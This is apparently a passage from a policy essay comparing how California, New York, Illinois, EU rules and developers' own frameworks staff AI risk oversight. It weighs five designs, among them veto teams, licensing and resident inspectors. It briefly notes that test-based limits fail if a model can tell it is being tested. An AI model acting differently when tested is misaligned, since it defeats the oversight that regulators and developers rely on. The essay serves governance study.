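SB 53 gives more protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

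These protections are strong for an employee who has found a specific danger. An employee who complains that nobody understands the new model has a weaker claim, because this lack of understanding is not obviously a specific danger.

The governor signed an amended version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, and they must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also requires them to name three contacts to receive the state's questions. The contacts don't need to know anything about the models, and one person could legally serve as all three. The Act has no section on whistleblowers,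 so employees must rely on the state's general protections.

Illinois comes closest to checking a developer's staff. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an outside auditor to assess the developer's internal controls every year, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its safety framework. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the findings. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York require no such audits. The Illinois law also protects whistleblowers and requires internal reporting processes, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

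Illinois requires technical expertise of the auditor but not of the developer. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring people who know about the safety of frontier models, while the senior personnel it assesses need only be responsible and empowered. Developers already have plenty of experts, as legislators probably assumed, but an expert in the research department doesn't help if the person with the power to object, such as a lawyer, lacks that expertise.

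| Text | Must anyone understand the model? | What it provides for staff | Can they stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Its capacities and limitations, in high-risk uses | Competence, training, authority and support for overseers | Yes, in the deployer's own use |
| AI Act, Article 4 | No specific level | Measures to support AI literacy | No |
| Code of Practice | No, but testers need relevant expertise | Separate risk executive, resources, access for testers | No express power |
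| SB 53, California | No | Whistleblower protection, anonymous channel | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | No | Three named contacts | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | No, but auditors need access to experts | Audit of senior staff's powers, whistleblower protection | No |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls California's approach "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. An Illinois auditor can at least discover that a safety officer has less power in practice than the developer's framework describes.

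### Who signs off at the developers

Companies' own frameworks are more specific about who decides than the laws are. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the board and trust must approve only in what GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls "special cases".

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 leaves approval of its plans to internal bodies such as an AGI Safety Council. At both companies, the people who run the tests advise someone more senior.

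The companies can also redesign these roles. Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Frequent revision makes sense while models change quickly, but a safety officer whose powers come from a company policy can lose them in the next version.

### Schuett's three lines

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), did much to develop the idea of giving these roles a firmer structure. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), he applied the three lines of defence model used by banks to AI companies, with research and product teams as the first line. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), he argued that auditors who report to the board could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive complaints from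 whistleblowers. He also warned that auditing slows the company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice.

Later work has mostly built on this structure. The EU's Code of Practice contains a version of all three lines. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, makes governance one of four parts of risk management, along with identifying, analysing and treating risks. Illinois adds an outside check on the firm's own staff. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53 cites, focuses instead on transparency, whistleblowers and third-party assessment.

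An internal auditor mainly checks a process. The auditor can confirm that the risk team tested a model before launch and that the board read the results, even if nobody at the company could interpret them. Schuett's structure therefore helps most with independence and with keeping the board informed. It doesn't ensure that anyone understands the model or has the power to stop it. Five designs are meant to fill these gaps.

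### A named person who understands the model

The simplest design would extend ASIC's guidance to frontier developers. The law would require each developer to name someone who understands the model, and a regulator could question that person at any time.

Nobody at a frontier developer understands the whole model, so a duty to employ someone who does, if taken literally, would force someone to sign a false statement. That person might then take the blame for a decision executives made.

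The duty could instead specify what the person must know, such as what behaviour the training rewarded, which dangerous abilities the company tested for, which tests the model failed, what it did that nobody could explain, and who objected to its release. A capable person can know all this even if nobody understands how the model works internally. One person could not know it all for every part of a large company's work, so the law might allow the company to name several people, each covering a defined area.

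This would improve verifiability a little, because an interviewer can tell a fluent answer from a confused one more easily than a supervisor can judge a neural network. It would hardly change competence, since developers already employ the experts. The named person would still have no independence or authority. If a company ignored that person's objections, the regulator would have someone well informed to question about the bad decision, but the design would not have prevented it.

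### A team that can stop a model

The second design gives a protected internal team the power to block certain steps, such as starting a very large training run, using a new model inside the company or releasing it. The company would pay the team in cash instead of shares, and could dismiss a member only after telling the regulator why. The team would have the right to contact the regulator without the company's permission. It would belong to Schuett's second line, not to internal audit, because auditors who blocked a launch would later have to audit their own decision.

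Companies will object that such a team would refuse too often. Its members would share the blame for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product, so refusing would always be the safer choice for them. Refusals could also lead to deaths if they delayed a model that helps doctors.

Giving the board a right to overrule the team would address much of this. The board would have to put its reasons in writing and send a copy to the regulator the same day. Suppose the team reviews 60 decisions in a year and refuses six, and the board overrules one of those refusals. The regulator then has one file to read closely instead of 60, about a case the company's own experts thought was seriously dangerous.

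The voting rule matters too. Suppose the team has five members, each of whom would spot a serious fault half the time and wrongly object to a sound model 5% of the time.

| Members needed to stop a model | Faulty models stopped | Sound models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 97% | 23% |
| Two of five | 81% | 2% |
| Three of five | 50% | 0.1% |

Letting two members stop a model seems the best compromise here, although most committees would choose majority rule by habit. The figures assume that members judge independently, but in practice they would read the same test results and talk to each other, so the differences between the rules would be smaller.

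This design gives the team authority and much of the independence it needs, the two conditions that existing laws neglect most. It doesn't make the model easier to understand, and the company still chooses the team. A regulator could plant errors to check whether members are too timid to report them.

### Professionals with a licence to lose

Engineers, doctors and actuaries answer to a professional body as well as to an employer. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people. The engineers had approved a change to the hanging rods that doubled the load on a connection, and nobody had calculated whether the connection would hold. Missouri later revoked the licences of two of them. If the law allowed only licensed people to sign a frontier model's risk assessment, an employee pressured to sign one could reply that doing so might end their career at every developer.

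The analogy fails because the Missouri engineers' profession knew how to do the missing calculation, while frontier AI has no accepted calculation that shows a model to be safe. An examination would therefore test methods that may be out of date within a year. FINRA's examination for trading algorithm designers avoids this problem only by testing the law instead of the algorithm. An examination could also keep out people from unusual backgrounds, who have contributed a good deal to the field.

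A licence could cover conduct instead of technical knowledge. Licensed staff would promise not to sign off on tests they had not checked, not to hide known failures, and to report anyone who pressed them to do either. A disciplinary panel would not need to know how the model works to judge whether someone had broken these promises.

Licensing on these terms would support employees' independence but give them no more authority, because the company could still overrule an employee who refused to sign. The threat of losing a licence would also be weaker than in medicine, since an employee whose shares have made them rich may not need another job. Membership of a profession also doesn't guarantee good judgement, as Equitable Life's actuaries showed.

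### Inspectors who stay at the company

Governments already station inspectors in some dangerous or important businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan in 2012. Resident inspectors at a frontier developer could attend launch meetings, read objections and check what the company had told the public about its unreleased models. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to admit embedded evaluators, who do some of this work.

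JPMorgan is also the best argument against the design. The OCC had those 65 people in the building and had the e-mails about the new VaR model, but it asked no questions. Frontier AI is harder to understand, and governments struggle to hire people who understand it. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the European Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They assumed the rules would cover five to 15 developers. If half of those 100 people worked on site, each developer would get between three and ten.

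Three inspectors would be too few to check a frontier model, but they could check how the company treats the people who do. For example, they could see that nobody had answered a safety researcher's objection without knowing whether the objection was right. The Commission could also copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which the chairs praise for headhunting, faster recruitment and better pay. Developers could pay for the inspectors, since New York already plans to charge developers for the cost of supervising them. If ten developers paid for five inspectors each, at $500,000 per inspector, each developer would pay $2.5 million, or 0.5% of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large.

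Resident inspectors would improve verifiability more than any other design, especially for models that never leave the company. They would not improve understandability, and they would add to authority only if they could stop a model themselves. They might also come to share the developer's assumptions, which is a reason to rotate them.

### A list of what nobody understands

The fifth design assumes that developers cannot fully understand their models. The law would require each developer to state what it cannot explain about a model and what it has not tested, and would limit the model's use accordingly. Bank supervisors have taken a similar approach. The ECB, for example, restricted how banks could use weak models.

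Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that pays invoices. An earlier version sometimes paid the same invoice twice, and nobody knows why. The new version makes no mistakes in 3,000 realistic tests, so the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 payments. If the regulator tolerates *h* failures a day and the agent has passed *N* tests without a failure, the limit on daily payments is *hN*/3. If the regulator tolerates one failure a day, the limit is 1,000 payments after 3,000 tests without a failure, and 10,000 after 30,000.

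If even one failure from a danger would be intolerable, *h* is zero and so is the limit, however many tests the model passes. The developer would then have to explain the behaviour or find a safeguard that works without an explanation. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and this assumption fails if the model can tell that it is being tested.

Such a rule would impose one limit for each gap a developer admits, so it would penalize an honest developer that lists ten gaps more than a careless rival that lists two. The worst gaps may also be missing from these lists because nobody has noticed them.

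Reversing the default would remove much of this incentive. High-stakes uses would stay prohibited until the developer had shown evidence for each, so it would gain nothing by leaving a gap off the list. Investigators could also compare the list with what staff had written internally. SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The same exception would protect a developer that had honestly missed something, but not one that deleted an entry its researchers had written.

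This is the only design that deals directly with understandability, although it limits the damage from ignorance without reducing the ignorance itself. It also gives firms a reason to do interpretability research, because an explanation would open up new uses. But its effect depends on who writes the list. Employees who fear for their jobs will write a short one, so the design would work better alongside a protected team.

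| Design | Mainly repairs | Leaves unrepaired | How it could become ceremonial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Verifiability, slightly | Understandability, independence, authority | The person learns prepared answers |
| Team that can stop a model | Authority, independence | Understandability | The company appoints people who never object |
| Licensed professionals | Independence | Understandability, authority | Members sign whatever their colleagues sign |
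| Resident inspectors | Verifiability | Understandability, usually authority | Inspectors adopt the developer's assumptions |
| List of what nobody understands | Harm from failed understandability | Independence, authority | The list becomes long and vague |

### The case against any staffing duty

Cost is the weakest argument against these designs. A team of 30 people at $1 million each would cost 6% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, but only 0.06% for one with revenue of $50 billion. This difference is a reason to scale the duty to the company's size, as the Code of Practice does for smaller firms.

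The shortage of experts is more serious. If ten developers each needed 30 reviewers who did no other research, they would need 300 people, three times as many as the Code's chairs wanted for the Commission's AI safety unit. Developers can pay more than governments, so a staffing duty might leave regulators without the people who could check compliance with it. But most of the reviewers would probably come from the developers' own research teams, as when Anthropic moved staff to alignment. That would slow the companies' research on new capabilities, which is good or bad depending on how dangerous one thinks that research is.

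A staffing duty could also make people less careful, as appointing risk officers may have done at banks. After an accident, a developer would point to its safety team, and judges might defer to it as they did to equal-opportunity offices. Legislators could reduce this danger by specifying that having a team is no defence in court and that only the team's record counts.

The most persuasive objection is that governments would do more good by spending the same money on outside testing. Outside testers do not depend on the developer for promotion, and they can compare several companies' models. The Code already calls for independent evaluators in most cases. However, a developer can proceed without them if it finds nobody qualified after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

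But the experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues suggests that outside testing works much better with help from inside the company. Testers need someone there who can give them access to the model's internals and training data, and who knows which strange results are worth investigating. Testers also usually arrive when a model is nearly finished. By then the company has already chosen what to reward in training, and its staff may have used the model for months. If a government could choose only one of the two, it should probably choose outside testing for models on sale to the public, and a protected team for models that only the developer uses.
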